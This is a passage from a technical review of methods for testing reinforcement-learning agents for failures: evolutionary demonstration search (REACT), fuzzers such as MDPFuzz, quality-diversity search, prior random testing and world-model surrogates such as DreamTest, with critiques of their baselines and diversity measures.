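A likely cause is that fidelity describes a set, whereas the genetic algorithm needs a score for each run. One natural choice is the distance between a run's return and the average return of the current set. Suppose nine runs return 40 and one returns −100, so the average is 26. Another failure would score 126 and another success only 14, so the search would replace successes with failures. Once all ten runs return −100, the set has no spread. If the program scores each run only when it is added, as in the 2024 algorithm,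 the failures keep their high scores and the search does not detect the lost spread.

The table partly supports this explanation. In four of its five rows, the fidelity search scored between 0.249 and 0.336, with little variation between repetitions, although random starts in those rows scored anywhere from 0.106 to 1.486. Such similar scores from such different policies suggest that the search kept ending in nearly uniform sets. On the open grid, the search's runs were also less spread out than the random ones. The arm policy with 100,000 steps is an exception. The same search scored 2.487 there, the highest score in the table, and the published results don't explain why.

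Scoring whole sets, as DeepGD does, would fix this. On the open grid, with an agent that always takes its most probable action, choosing the best set of ten from all 81 runs would give the highest fidelity that ten different starts can reach. Readers could then see whether REACT's 0.744 is close to that maximum or far below it.

### Why the advantage fades with training

For the arm policy trained for 50,000 steps, all three terms contributed to the joint fitness throughout the search. At 100,000 steps, local diversity and certainty contributed less as the search went on, and at 150,000 their contributions declined noticeably further. Over the same range, REACT's score fell from eight times the score of random starts to slightly below it.

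A well-trained agent behaves similarly wherever it starts. It moves straight towards the target and is confident at nearly every step, so most runs have similar certainty values and similarly direct paths. This shrinks the local term, so population diversity largely determines selection. Population diversity still varies because the gripper can start in different parts of the workspace, however good the policy is.

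The search therefore spreads out the starting positions, and Altmann and colleagues found that the evolved runs covered more of the workspace than the other sets. This does not improve fidelity if the arm succeeds from every starting position. All the sets for the 150,000-step policy had an optimality gap of effectively zero, so the small differences in return probably depend mostly on how far the gripper had to travel.

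The position of the arm's target may even have made wide coverage a disadvantage, although Altmann and colleagues don't discuss this. If the starts come from a cube with sides of 0.5 centred on the target, its eight corners are as far apart as starts can be, and a search for population diversity should favour them. But every corner is 0.43 from the target, so a consistent policy needs about the same number of steps from each and earns nearly equal returns. Random starts lie at many different distances, from almost zero to 0.43, and give a wider range of returns. On the open grid, the target appears to be in a corner, so spreading out the starts widens the range of returns and raises fidelity. Repeating the search with the arm's target at one side of the cube would show whether its position matters.

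Altmann and colleagues argue that the evolved demonstrations for the mature policy are more informative than their fidelity suggests, because they show the arm coping with extreme positions. They have a point, since ten successes from the edges of the workspace are better evidence of a robust policy than ten near the middle, and fidelity does not measure this difference. But a tester could choose such starts by hand, just as they could choose the corners of the grid that gave perfect walks.

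Altmann and colleagues still distinguish between early and mature policies in the abstract of the 2026 journal version. The evidence for a trend is thin because it comes from only three policies on one task. Returns from random starts also varied much more for the 100,000-step policy than for the policies trained for less or more time, so they did not become steadily more uniform with training.

### The earlier arm experiment

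The 2024 preprint contains a different arm experiment, now mainly of historical interest. Altmann and colleagues trained policies for 100,000, 3 million and 5 million steps, and searched for sets of 30 starts with the six-coordinate encoding described earlier. They judged the sets by returns and lengths instead of fidelity.

When started from the initial state used in training, the three policies had similar returns of about −1.8, −1.7 and −1.6. They differed more in how far the gripper travelled, which was 0.73 for the least-trained policy and 0.12 and 0.11 for the others. Random starts added no useful information about the returns. But the longer a policy had trained, the more the returns of REACT's demonstrations varied and the lower their median was. One demonstration, whose path was far from all the others, also exposed a weakness in the 3-million-step policy.

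The researchers read this as overfitting, meaning the longer-trained policies had adapted too closely to the starts they saw in training. The search went beyond those starts. In training, the gripper began at the centre of a cube with sides of 0.3 and the target was somewhere inside it, so the two were at most 0.26 apart. If the search could put both anywhere in the cube, they could be up to 0.52 apart.

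Overfitting is plausible, but the search evolved a separate set of starts for each policy, so the sets may differ in difficulty. If the starts for the 5-million-step policy were further from their targets, its returns would be lower even if it were the best of the three. The researchers could check this by pooling the 90 starts and running every policy from all of them. That would take 270 runs, compared with an estimated 38,000 in each search.

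REACT revealed most about the longest-trained policies in the 2024 arm experiment, but gained most on the least-trained policy in the 2025 one. However, the policy that Altmann and colleagues call converged in 2025 had trained for only a twentieth as long as the 3-million-step policy. The 2025 search also varied only the gripper's position and used far fewer runs. A rare fault that turns up in 38,000 runs may not turn up in 530, so the 2025 results can't show that REACT reveals nothing new about mature policies.

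### Unequal budgets

A more basic problem with the comparison to random starts is that the search keeps ten of about 530 runs, while the random baseline is only the first ten. REACT's higher scores therefore combine the effects of the fitness function, evolution and having 53 times as many runs to choose from.

The random baseline is too small to show whether evolution helped on the open grid. Drawing 530 random starts with REACT's encoding would cover all 81 cells nearly nine times out of ten, but the baseline can reach at most ten cells, or about 12 per cent of the grid. Altmann and colleagues observe that random search sometimes missed the starts from which the agent stands still, and the small number of random runs is enough to explain this.

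The grid with holes has even fewer possible starts. The arm is a better test because it has 134 million possible starts, and the search has to find good regions after trying almost none of them in 530 runs. But the random baseline for the arm is again only ten runs, so the eightfold gain for the 50,000-step policy is ambiguous in the same way. The imbalance was larger in the 2024 experiment, which compared about 38,000 search runs with 30 random ones.

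Somebody who has time to watch ten runs, and would otherwise pick ten starts at random, can use the baseline in the table to see what they might gain from REACT. A viewer's time is scarcer than computing time, so it is sensible to simulate 530 runs to choose ten. The difference in the number of runs matters when the results are used as evidence for evolutionary search, because a much simpler program might choose equally good runs from the same 530.

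### A fairer baseline

Such a program would draw 530 random starts, run the agent from each, and select the ten most distinct runs. It could begin with any run, then repeatedly add the run furthest from its nearest neighbour among those already chosen, until it had ten. This selection needs fewer than 5,000 comparisons between runs and no further simulation.

The distance could be the one that REACT uses for population diversity, or it could include local diversity and certainty as well. By keeping the distance the same and changing only where the starts come from, the researchers could separate the two parts of their method:

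- The difference between ten random runs and the ten most distinct of 530 random runs would show how much selection contributes.
- The difference between those ten selected runs and REACT's ten would show how much evolution contributes.

On the open grid, evolution will probably add little, because random starts already reach nearly every cell. It could even do worse than the simpler program, because REACT permanently discards runs as it goes, whereas the simpler program chooses from all 530.

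The outcome is harder to predict in larger spaces. Altmann and colleagues expect random sampling to scale poorly when the search also varies the target or the layout, since evolutionary methods can build on promising candidates. This is reasonable if similar starts lead to similar runs. But if a small shift in the start changes the run completely, the offspring of an unusual run are no more likely to be unusual than a random start is. The 2024 arm experiment, with its six coordinates, would have been a good test, but its random baseline had only 30 runs.

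Another baseline could spread ten starts evenly through the space, for instance along the edges of the grid and in its middle, regardless of the agent's behaviour. It would need only ten runs, like the existing random baseline, and would remove much of the advantage that REACT gets simply from placing its starts far apart. If REACT found failures that these starts missed, that would be evidence that searching over runs is worth the extra computation.

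## Whether searching for diversity finds more kinds of failure

REACT's experiments compare sets of runs by their returns, without counting failures. Researchers who test policies for faults count the failures they find, and several have compared searches that reward variety with random testing.

A count of faults can mislead because it usually treats every failing run as a separate fault. A hundred crashes from neighbouring starting positions count as a hundred faults, even if they all come from a single mistake in the policy that one repair would fix. Fault diversity means how many different kinds of fault a set contains and how evenly it covers them. Mazouni and colleagues observed in 2024 that earlier work on policy testing had tried to maximise the number of faults, regardless of what those faults revealed.

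The cause of a neural network's failure is hard to see, so researchers group failures by their initial states, paths or outcomes. These groupings can differ, as they did in Lunar Lander and Taxi.

### Rewarding runs that look unfamiliar

MDPFuzz, the fuzzer that alters initial states and checks that they are solvable, rewards unfamiliar runs as one of three guides to its search. The other two are the return and what Pang and colleagues call sensitivity. To measure the sensitivity of a start, the program shifts the start slightly, runs the agent again, and divides the change in return by the size of the shift:

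sensitivity(*s*₀) = | *R*(*s*₀) − *R*(*s*₀ + Δ) | / ‖Δ‖

In an earlier example, an agent walks eight steps from a corner to the target but freezes if it starts one cell lower. With the rewards of REACT's grid, these runs return 42 and −100, so the sensitivity is 142 per cell. Certainty could fail to distinguish the runs, since the policy may be equally confident in both. MDPFuzz picks starts for mutation in proportion to their sensitivity. If three starts have sensitivities of 6, 3 and 1, it picks them 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the time.

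To judge how familiar a run looks, MDPFuzz fits two Gaussian mixtures, which are sums of bell-shaped curves, to the states of earlier runs. One mixture gives the density *p*(*s*) of a single state, and the other gives the density *p*(*s*, *s′*) of a state together with the one that follows it. Since each state depends only on the one before, the program can combine them into a density for the whole run:

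density = *p*(*s*₀) × Π *p*(*s*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁) / *p*(*s*ₜ)

A low density means that the earlier runs rarely passed through these states in this order. Measuring density serves a similar purpose to population diversity in REACT, but REACT compares a new run only with the current set, so it can rediscover behaviour that it has already discarded.

If a run crashes, MDPFuzz records its initial state as a fault. Otherwise, the initial state joins the pool for further mutation if its return is lower than that of the state it was mutated from, or if its density is below 0.01. Pang and colleagues chose a density model because it is fast. In their driving task, comparing a new run directly with 1,000 stored ones took 54 seconds, while computing the density took a quarter of a second regardless of how many runs came before. They tested five models for 12 hours each and found 598 crashes in total.

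They also reported that MDPFuzz found more crashes than a version without the density model. Mazouni and Gotlieb examined the code and found reason to doubt this comparison. The code included the simpler version for only one of the four tasks, and that version still computed the densities without using them. In a comparison with a time limit, the unused computation leaves the simpler version less time to run tests. Mazouni and Gotlieb suspect that the original experiments had this flaw.

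They fixed bugs in the original code and removed the density computation from the simpler version, which they call Fuzzer. Fuzzer then found more faults than MDPFuzz in three of the four tasks, all except CARLA. In Coop Navi, they reproduced the original result only when they left at least one of the bugs in place.

They then rewrote both programs from the published description, added Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Taxi, and included random testing, which the original study lacked. Every method received 5,000 tests, so the time spent on densities no longer affected the count. They repeated each search five times, or three times for CARLA.

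Both fuzzers found more faults than random testing in six of the seven tasks, and all three methods did equally well in Lunar Lander. Fuzzer found at least as many faults as MDPFuzz in every task, with 175 per cent more in ACAS Xu and 33 per cent more in CARLA. In every task except CARLA, MDPFuzz spent more time computing densities than testing the agent. Mazouni and Gotlieb tried three values of the threshold and twenty combinations of the model's other settings, but none made the density guidance worthwhile.

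This is strong evidence against the density model in MDPFuzz but weaker evidence against rewarding unfamiliar runs in general. Mazouni and Gotlieb noticed that most density values were either close to zero or practically infinite. Multiplying many factors tends to produce such extremes. Over 100 steps, a typical factor of 0.9 gives a product of about 0.00003, and one of 1.1 gives about 14,000. The model could therefore separate familiar runs from unfamiliar ones but could hardly measure degrees of familiarity.

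The comparison also counts faults, but rewarding unfamiliar runs might be expected to increase the variety of faults. Mazouni and Gotlieb examined variety only by projecting the faults onto two dimensions. In four tasks, the faults found by all three methods were spread similarly. In CARLA and Coop Navi, random testing found a wide range of faults, while the fuzzers concentrated on certain clusters. These projections are only a rough guide, since a CARLA start has 406 numbers and reducing it to two dimensions loses most of that information.

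A later comparison, *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026), suggests the same, though. MDPFuzz found the most crashes of all the fuzzers tested, but they were mostly similar. When the researchers grouped the crashes in CARLA by the agent's behaviour, MDPFuzz scored lower on diversity than random testing. No fuzzer ranked first for diversity of both starting states and behaviour, and the rankings changed from task to task.

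### Keeping the worst run of each kind

Quality-diversity search builds variety into the archive. Mazouni and colleagues adapted it to policy testing by keeping the policy fixed and evolving the initial states. The behaviour descriptor still records how the agent acted, but the quality score is the negated return, so each cell of the archive keeps the run with the lowest return. They used the return because a pass-or-fail verdict doesn't show whether the search is getting closer to a failure. After the search, they used the verdict to identify the archived runs that failed.

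They tested MAP-Elites, novelty search, MDPFuzz and random testing on Bipedal Walker, Lunar Lander and Taxi. Each method had 5,000 tests, and they repeated every search ten times. MAP-Elites and MDPFuzz used the first 1,000 tests for random starts. The table gives the number of faults relative to random testing.

| Task | MAP-Elites | Novelty search | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bipedal Walker | +30% | +56% | +17% |
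| Lunar Lander | +206% | +152% | about equal |
| Taxi | +12% | −23% | −27% |

MAP-Elites beat random testing in every task. Novelty search, which ignores the return, did better than MAP-Elites in Bipedal Walker but worse than random testing in Taxi. Its results also varied more between repetitions. Mazouni and colleagues recommend searches that use both quality and diversity.

The increase in variety was less consistent. The number of archive cells containing at least one fault differed significantly from random testing only in Lunar Lander, where it was 189 per cent higher for MAP-Elites and 138 per cent higher for novelty search. In Bipedal Walker, novelty search found 56 per cent more faults, but they did not fill significantly more cells. By this measure, the extra faults were more examples of behaviour that random testing had also found.

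Even the result for Lunar Lander may mostly reflect the larger number of faults. For a policy from the same public collection, Mazouni and Gotlieb measured a failure rate of about 0.5 per cent. At that rate, 5,000 random tests would find about 25 faults, and MAP-Elites would find about 75. The archive has 2,500 cells, so unless the faults are very similar, even 75 would mostly fall into separate cells, and the number of filled cells would be almost the same as the number of faults.

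The Taxi result also conflicts with the replication. Both studies used a map of the same size and 5,000 tests, but MDPFuzz found fewer faults than random testing in the quality-diversity study and more in the replication. One possible reason is that the quality-diversity study counted only distinct faults, and small changes to the few whole numbers that define a start can easily produce the same start twice. The agents and mutations may also have differed, but whatever the cause, the ranking of methods on a single small task is unreliable.

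The return is a doubtful quality score when some starts are harder than others, because the search fills its archive with starts from which no policy could do well. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan et al., 2024) describes MADRID, a method that searches a football simulator for varied situations that expose weaknesses in a trained team. MADRID avoids the problem by scoring each situation by regret, the gap between the best possible return and the tested policy's return.

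A tester has to estimate regret with a reference policy, much as Witty and colleagues used benchmark agents. In a game between two teams, the tester can have the reference policy and the tested policy each play the same side against the same opponent, then compare their results. If a goal scored counts as 1 and a goal conceded as −1, the estimated regret is 0 when both policies concede from a position, and 2 when the tested policy concedes and the reference policy scores.

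MADRID builds its archive with a version of MAP-Elites that adapts its mutations to what has worked so far. Its experiments include two simpler searches. One fills an archive only with random situations, and the other draws random situations without an archive. Comparing MADRID with the random search that has an archive isolates the effect of mutating old situations to make new ones.

### When the return gives no warning

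A search guided by low returns works only if the return falls before the agent fails. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, argue that the returns of well-trained agents often don't. In their Cart Pole task, an agent that keeps the pole up for 500 steps gets a return of 500 whether it stayed steady or nearly dropped the pole, so the return can't guide the search towards the runs that came close to failure.

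The proposed method, Prior Random Testing, uses knowledge of the task to choose tests. It starts with the conditions that the tester expects to be hardest and otherwise spreads the tests evenly. For example, Cart Pole is harder when the cart starts near the end of its allowed range and the pole is already moving, and Lunar Lander is harder when the spacecraft gets a stronger push. The method doesn't use the results of earlier tests, so it needs no returns, states or action probabilities.

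When a start has several coordinates, the program sets them one at a time. It finds the coordinate with the largest gap between existing tests and places the new value at or near the point furthest from them. It then keeps only the tests closest to that value and repeats this for the remaining coordinates. This is quicker than searching the whole space for its emptiest point.

The method tends to choose values near the edges of the range. Suppose a coordinate runs from 0 to 1 and the existing values are 0.2 and 0.7. The midpoint between them, 0.45, is 0.25 from each, while the edge at 1 is 0.3 from the nearest, so the program tries a value close to 1. If the hardest starts lie in the middle, a simple transformation can swap the edges and the centre. Lin and colleagues used this for Mountain Car, where they expected a car at rest in the valley to have the most trouble reaching the flag in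 time.

They trained agents that failed in fewer than 500 of 100,000 random tests and measured how many tests each method needed to find its first failure. The table shows averages over 20 repetitions.

| Task | Failures in 100,000 random tests | Prior Random Testing | Random testing | MAP-Elites | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 226 | 63 | 492 | 1,617 | 2,341 |
| Lunar Lander | 164 | 70 | 533 | 567 | 616 |
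| Mountain Car | 56 | 444 | 2,177 | 656 | 96 |
| Humanoid | 112 | 525 | 1,261 | 1,789 | 1,268 |

Prior Random Testing needed 58 to 87 per cent fewer tests than random testing to find a failure. The gain for Humanoid is probably too high, because random testing seems to have been unlucky in that task. Random testing found 112 failures in 100,000 tests, so it should need about 893 tests on average to find one, which would reduce the gain to 41 per cent. In Humanoid, Prior Random Testing's results were not statistically significantly different from those of MAP-Elites or CureFuzz, another fuzzer.

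The ranking of the other methods depended on the pattern of returns. In Cart Pole, where every successful run has the same return, MAP-Elites and MDPFuzz did much worse than random testing. In Lunar Lander, some successful landings had low returns and could lead the search to the wrong place. In Mountain Car, low returns surrounded the region of failure, and MDPFuzz needed only 96 tests, but this count appears to leave out 2,000 successful runs that Lin and colleagues gave it beforehand. Including them would bring its total close to random testing's.

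Mazouni and colleagues found a large gain for MAP-Elites in Lunar Lander, but they counted all failures after 5,000 tests, whereas Lin and colleagues measured how many tests it took to find the first. MAP-Elites begins with random starts, 1,000 of them in the settings that Lin and colleagues say they copied for this task. Random testing needed 533 tests on average to find a failure, so MAP-Elites probably found most of its first failures before it had evolved anything. Its advantage comes later, when it can mutate a failing start to produce more failures, which raises the total count but doesn't help find the first failure.

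Lin and colleagues also report that their method produced the most diverse tests, but they measured only how widely the starts were spread, and a method designed to spread out starts should do well on that measure. Their plots give more useful evidence about variety. In Cart Pole, MAP-Elites found many failures but missed those around one edge of the cart's range because it kept mutating failures it had already found.

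They then trained agents with three different algorithms on each of three tasks and mapped where the agents failed. Many failures formed solid blocks where one would expect from the task, whichever algorithm had trained the agent. Others were isolated points elsewhere. An agent can pass a hard test and fail an easier one, so testing only the hardest starting states would miss failures on easier ones. The method relies on spreading its starting states evenly to find these failures.

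Testers learn less about a particular policy from failures that many agents share, but these failures have other uses. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a way to select tests that are hard for several policies, so that testers can reuse them on new ones. A tester who wants to know how one policy differs from others needs the isolated failures, and Prior Random Testing's only advantage in finding these is its even spacing.

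The results give another reason to compare REACT with evenly spaced starts, because Prior Random Testing spreads its starts out to the edges without running the agent.

### Predicting failures before running the agent

Another way to run the agent less often is to train a surrogate, a fast model that predicts the result of a test. A search can then query the surrogate thousands of times and run the agent only on the most promising starts. Uesato and colleagues built an early example, a failure predictor trained on weaker versions of an agent. INDAGO, a later program, trains a neural network on the initial conditions and outcomes of the agent's training runs, then searches for conditions that the network predicts are likely to cause failure.

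*DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses more of the training record to train a world model, a neural network that predicts a run step by step. At each step, the network predicts the agent's action, the next state, the probability that the run ends there, and whether it would end in failure. It then predicts the next step from these predictions, so it can produce an imagined run without the simulator or the real agent.

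The score of an imagined run is

Σ (probability that the run ends at step *t*) × (predicted failure at step *t*)

and DreamTest averages this score over several imagined runs. For example, if a run has a 60 per cent chance of ending at step 10 with a failure prediction of 0.9, and otherwise ends at step 20 with a prediction of 0.1, it scores 0.54 + 0.04 = 0.58. Xu and colleagues use the score only to rank tests and don't treat it as a true probability.

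They tested three agents: one that parks a car, one that keeps a simulated humanoid upright, and DonkeyCar, which drives along a track using camera images. Only the humanoid's tests consist purely of the agent's initial state, given by 47 numbers for its joints and their speeds. The parking tests also vary the goal and the other parked cars, and the DonkeyCar tests vary the shape of the road.

Training records have a weakness for this purpose, because the agent keeps learning after each recorded run. Xu and colleagues repeated most of the recorded tests with the final agent. The result changed in 2 per cent of them for Parking, 8 per cent for Humanoid and 10 per cent for DonkeyCar. These percentages sound small, but most of the recorded runs were successes. Judging by the recorded failure rates, about 60 per cent of the old failures in Parking and Humanoid had become successes, as had nearly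 40 per cent in DonkeyCar. A tester who simply trusted the old records would report many faults that the final agent doesn't have. (Some results may have changed by chance, since Xu and colleagues ran each test only once.)

They measured how well the models predicted failures by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and equals the failure rate for a random one. With the updated results, DreamTest scored 0.12 for Parking, 0.20 for Humanoid and 0.42 for DonkeyCar. The best of five simpler surrogates scored 0.06, 0.18 and 0.30. A random ranking would score 0.01, 0.07 and 0.13, so all these models do better than chance, but none is accurate enough to replace the final test.

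Each method then proposed 50 tests to run with the real agent. Xu and colleagues counted only novel failures, meaning those whose conditions matched no failure in the training record. The surrogate results below come from groups of ten models and are averages over ten repetitions.

| How the 50 tests were chosen | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamTest, best of 3,000 random candidates | 6.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
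| DreamTest, genetic algorithm | 10.1 | 21.4 | 3.8 |
| DreamTest, hill climbing | 14.5 | 19.9 | 4.7 |
| Best other surrogate with any search | 11.2 | 17.6 | 6.8 |
| MDPFuzz or random testing | under 1 | 4 at most | under 1 |

The best version of DreamTest beat the best rival surrogate by 29 per cent in Parking, 79 per cent in DonkeyCar and 22 per cent in Humanoid, though the Humanoid difference was not significant. The comparison with MDPFuzz is weak evidence about fuzzing, because a fuzzer has barely started after 50 tests, and DreamTest had also learned from thousands of training runs.

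The first three rows are more relevant to evolutionary testing because they use the same predictor and differ only in how the program searches for high scores. Drawing 3,000 random candidates and keeping the best 50 worked as well as evolution in Humanoid and much better in DonkeyCar. The genetic algorithm and hill climbing did better only in Parking. REACT still lacks a comparison of this kind.

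The genetic algorithm did badly in DonkeyCar because it began with recorded failures and stayed close to them. On average, the agent failed almost 37 of the algorithm's 50 tests, but 33 of those failures were exact repeats from the training record. Xu and colleagues suggest that the accurate predictor made this worse by keeping the search in a region it correctly predicted to be dangerous. Less accurate ones sometimes led the search out of that region and towards other failures.

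Training a world model took about 20 minutes for Parking and Humanoid and about an hour for DonkeyCar, and the best results needed ten models. Ranking 3,000 candidates then took about 30 seconds. Training these models is worthwhile if each real test is slow or expensive, but it would make little sense on REACT's small grid.

A simpler predictor may also be enough when a test varies only the agent's initial state. Xu and colleagues tried predicting failures directly from what the world model had learned about the initial conditions, without simulating the run. The score barely changed for Humanoid (0.205 against 0.210 on the original records) but fell from 0.39 to 0.18 for DonkeyCar. They suggest that the humanoid's starting posture largely determines whether it falls, while whether the car fails depends on how it responds to the road.

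### What counts as a new kind of failure

The novel failures in these results are not necessarily new kinds of failure. Xu and colleagues rounded each number in the initial conditions to four decimal places and counted a failure as novel if its rounded numbers did not exactly match those of any recorded failure. The humanoid's initial conditions have 47 numbers, each of which can vary over a range of 0.06, and a failure that differs from a recorded one by about 0.0001 in a single number counts as novel.

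They therefore measured variety by grouping the failing runs into clusters with similar behaviour. They described each run by a single quantity over time, such as the height of the humanoid's torso or the car's distance from the centre of the road. For Parking, they used the car's position. Because the number of clusters is arbitrary, they repeated the analysis for every number from 2 to 40. When each surrogate ranked random candidates, DreamTest covered the most clusters at almost every setting. In DonkeyCar, however, several other surrogates covered more when the clusters were few and broad.

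This analysis depends on how Xu and colleagues handled runs of different lengths. They padded the shorter runs with zeros, and in DonkeyCar zero means that the car is exactly in the middle of the road. If two cars leave the road in the same way but at different times, the zeros begin at different points, and the program may place the crashes in different clusters. A tester who cares about how the car left the road could line up the runs at the moment of failure instead.

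*The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) describes a similar method that also measures how evenly the failures are spread over the clusters, using entropy. Ten failures split five and five between two clusters have an entropy of 1 bit, while a split of nine and one has 0.47 bits. The even split gives an engineer several examples of each kind of failure to work with. The same study clusters the initial conditions separately, which shows whether a search has found different behaviour or only different initial conditions.

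A larger set of failures will usually cover more clusters even if the search does nothing to promote variety. If a policy has ten equally common kinds of failure, ten failures drawn at random will cover 6.5 kinds on average, and twenty will cover 8.8. To find out whether a search favours variety, a tester should compare equal numbers of failures from each method, for instance by drawing ten at random from each set and counting the clusters. But the total number of kinds found within a budget is still what matters when choosing a tool.

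### When a reward for variety helps

Random testing works well when failures are fairly common and no single kind dominates. In the example with ten equally common kinds, a tester who finds twenty failures at random has seen most of the kinds. But if one kind accounts for 91 per cent of failures and the other nine for 1 per cent each, twenty random failures will cover only 2.6 kinds on average. A reward for variety is most useful in the second case, because it stops the common kind from filling the set.

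Population diversity helps less when failures of every kind are rare. The Mountain Car agent that Lin and colleagues tested failed in 56 of 100,000 random tests. With random starts, REACT's budget of about 530 runs would have a 26 per cent chance of finding at least one such failure. Population diversity would raise that chance only if the failing runs were far from the others or near starts that the search already favoured. The mixed results of novelty search show that this can be unreliable. A tester looking for faults would do better to combine population diversity with some signal of failure.

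The right signal depends on the task. The return works if it falls gradually as the agent gets closer to failing, but is useless in Cart Pole. Regret corrects for starts that are inherently hard, and a surrogate can learn from past failures if the training record is available. Sensitivity may suit policies that succeed from one start but fail from a nearby one, though each measurement needs another run. Fuzzer, the simpler version of MDPFuzz, did well using both sensitivity and return, but Mazouni and Gotlieb did not test how much each contributed.

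None of these experiments tests certainty as REACT defines it or isolates the effect of local diversity. Both measures could be part of a behaviour descriptor, but the descriptor should be chosen carefully, because in Bipedal Walker it determined whether novelty search beat random testing. A tester could try several descriptors on a policy with known faults and keep the one that best separates those faults.

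Variety becomes more important again once a search has a good signal of failure. In DonkeyCar, the genetic algorithm found crashes but kept returning to the same ones. If the set used to measure population diversity had included the recorded failures from the beginning, every exact repeat would have scored zero for diversity, as long as the car behaved the same way each time. Near-copies would have scored only slightly more, which would have pushed the search to look for crashes elsewhere.
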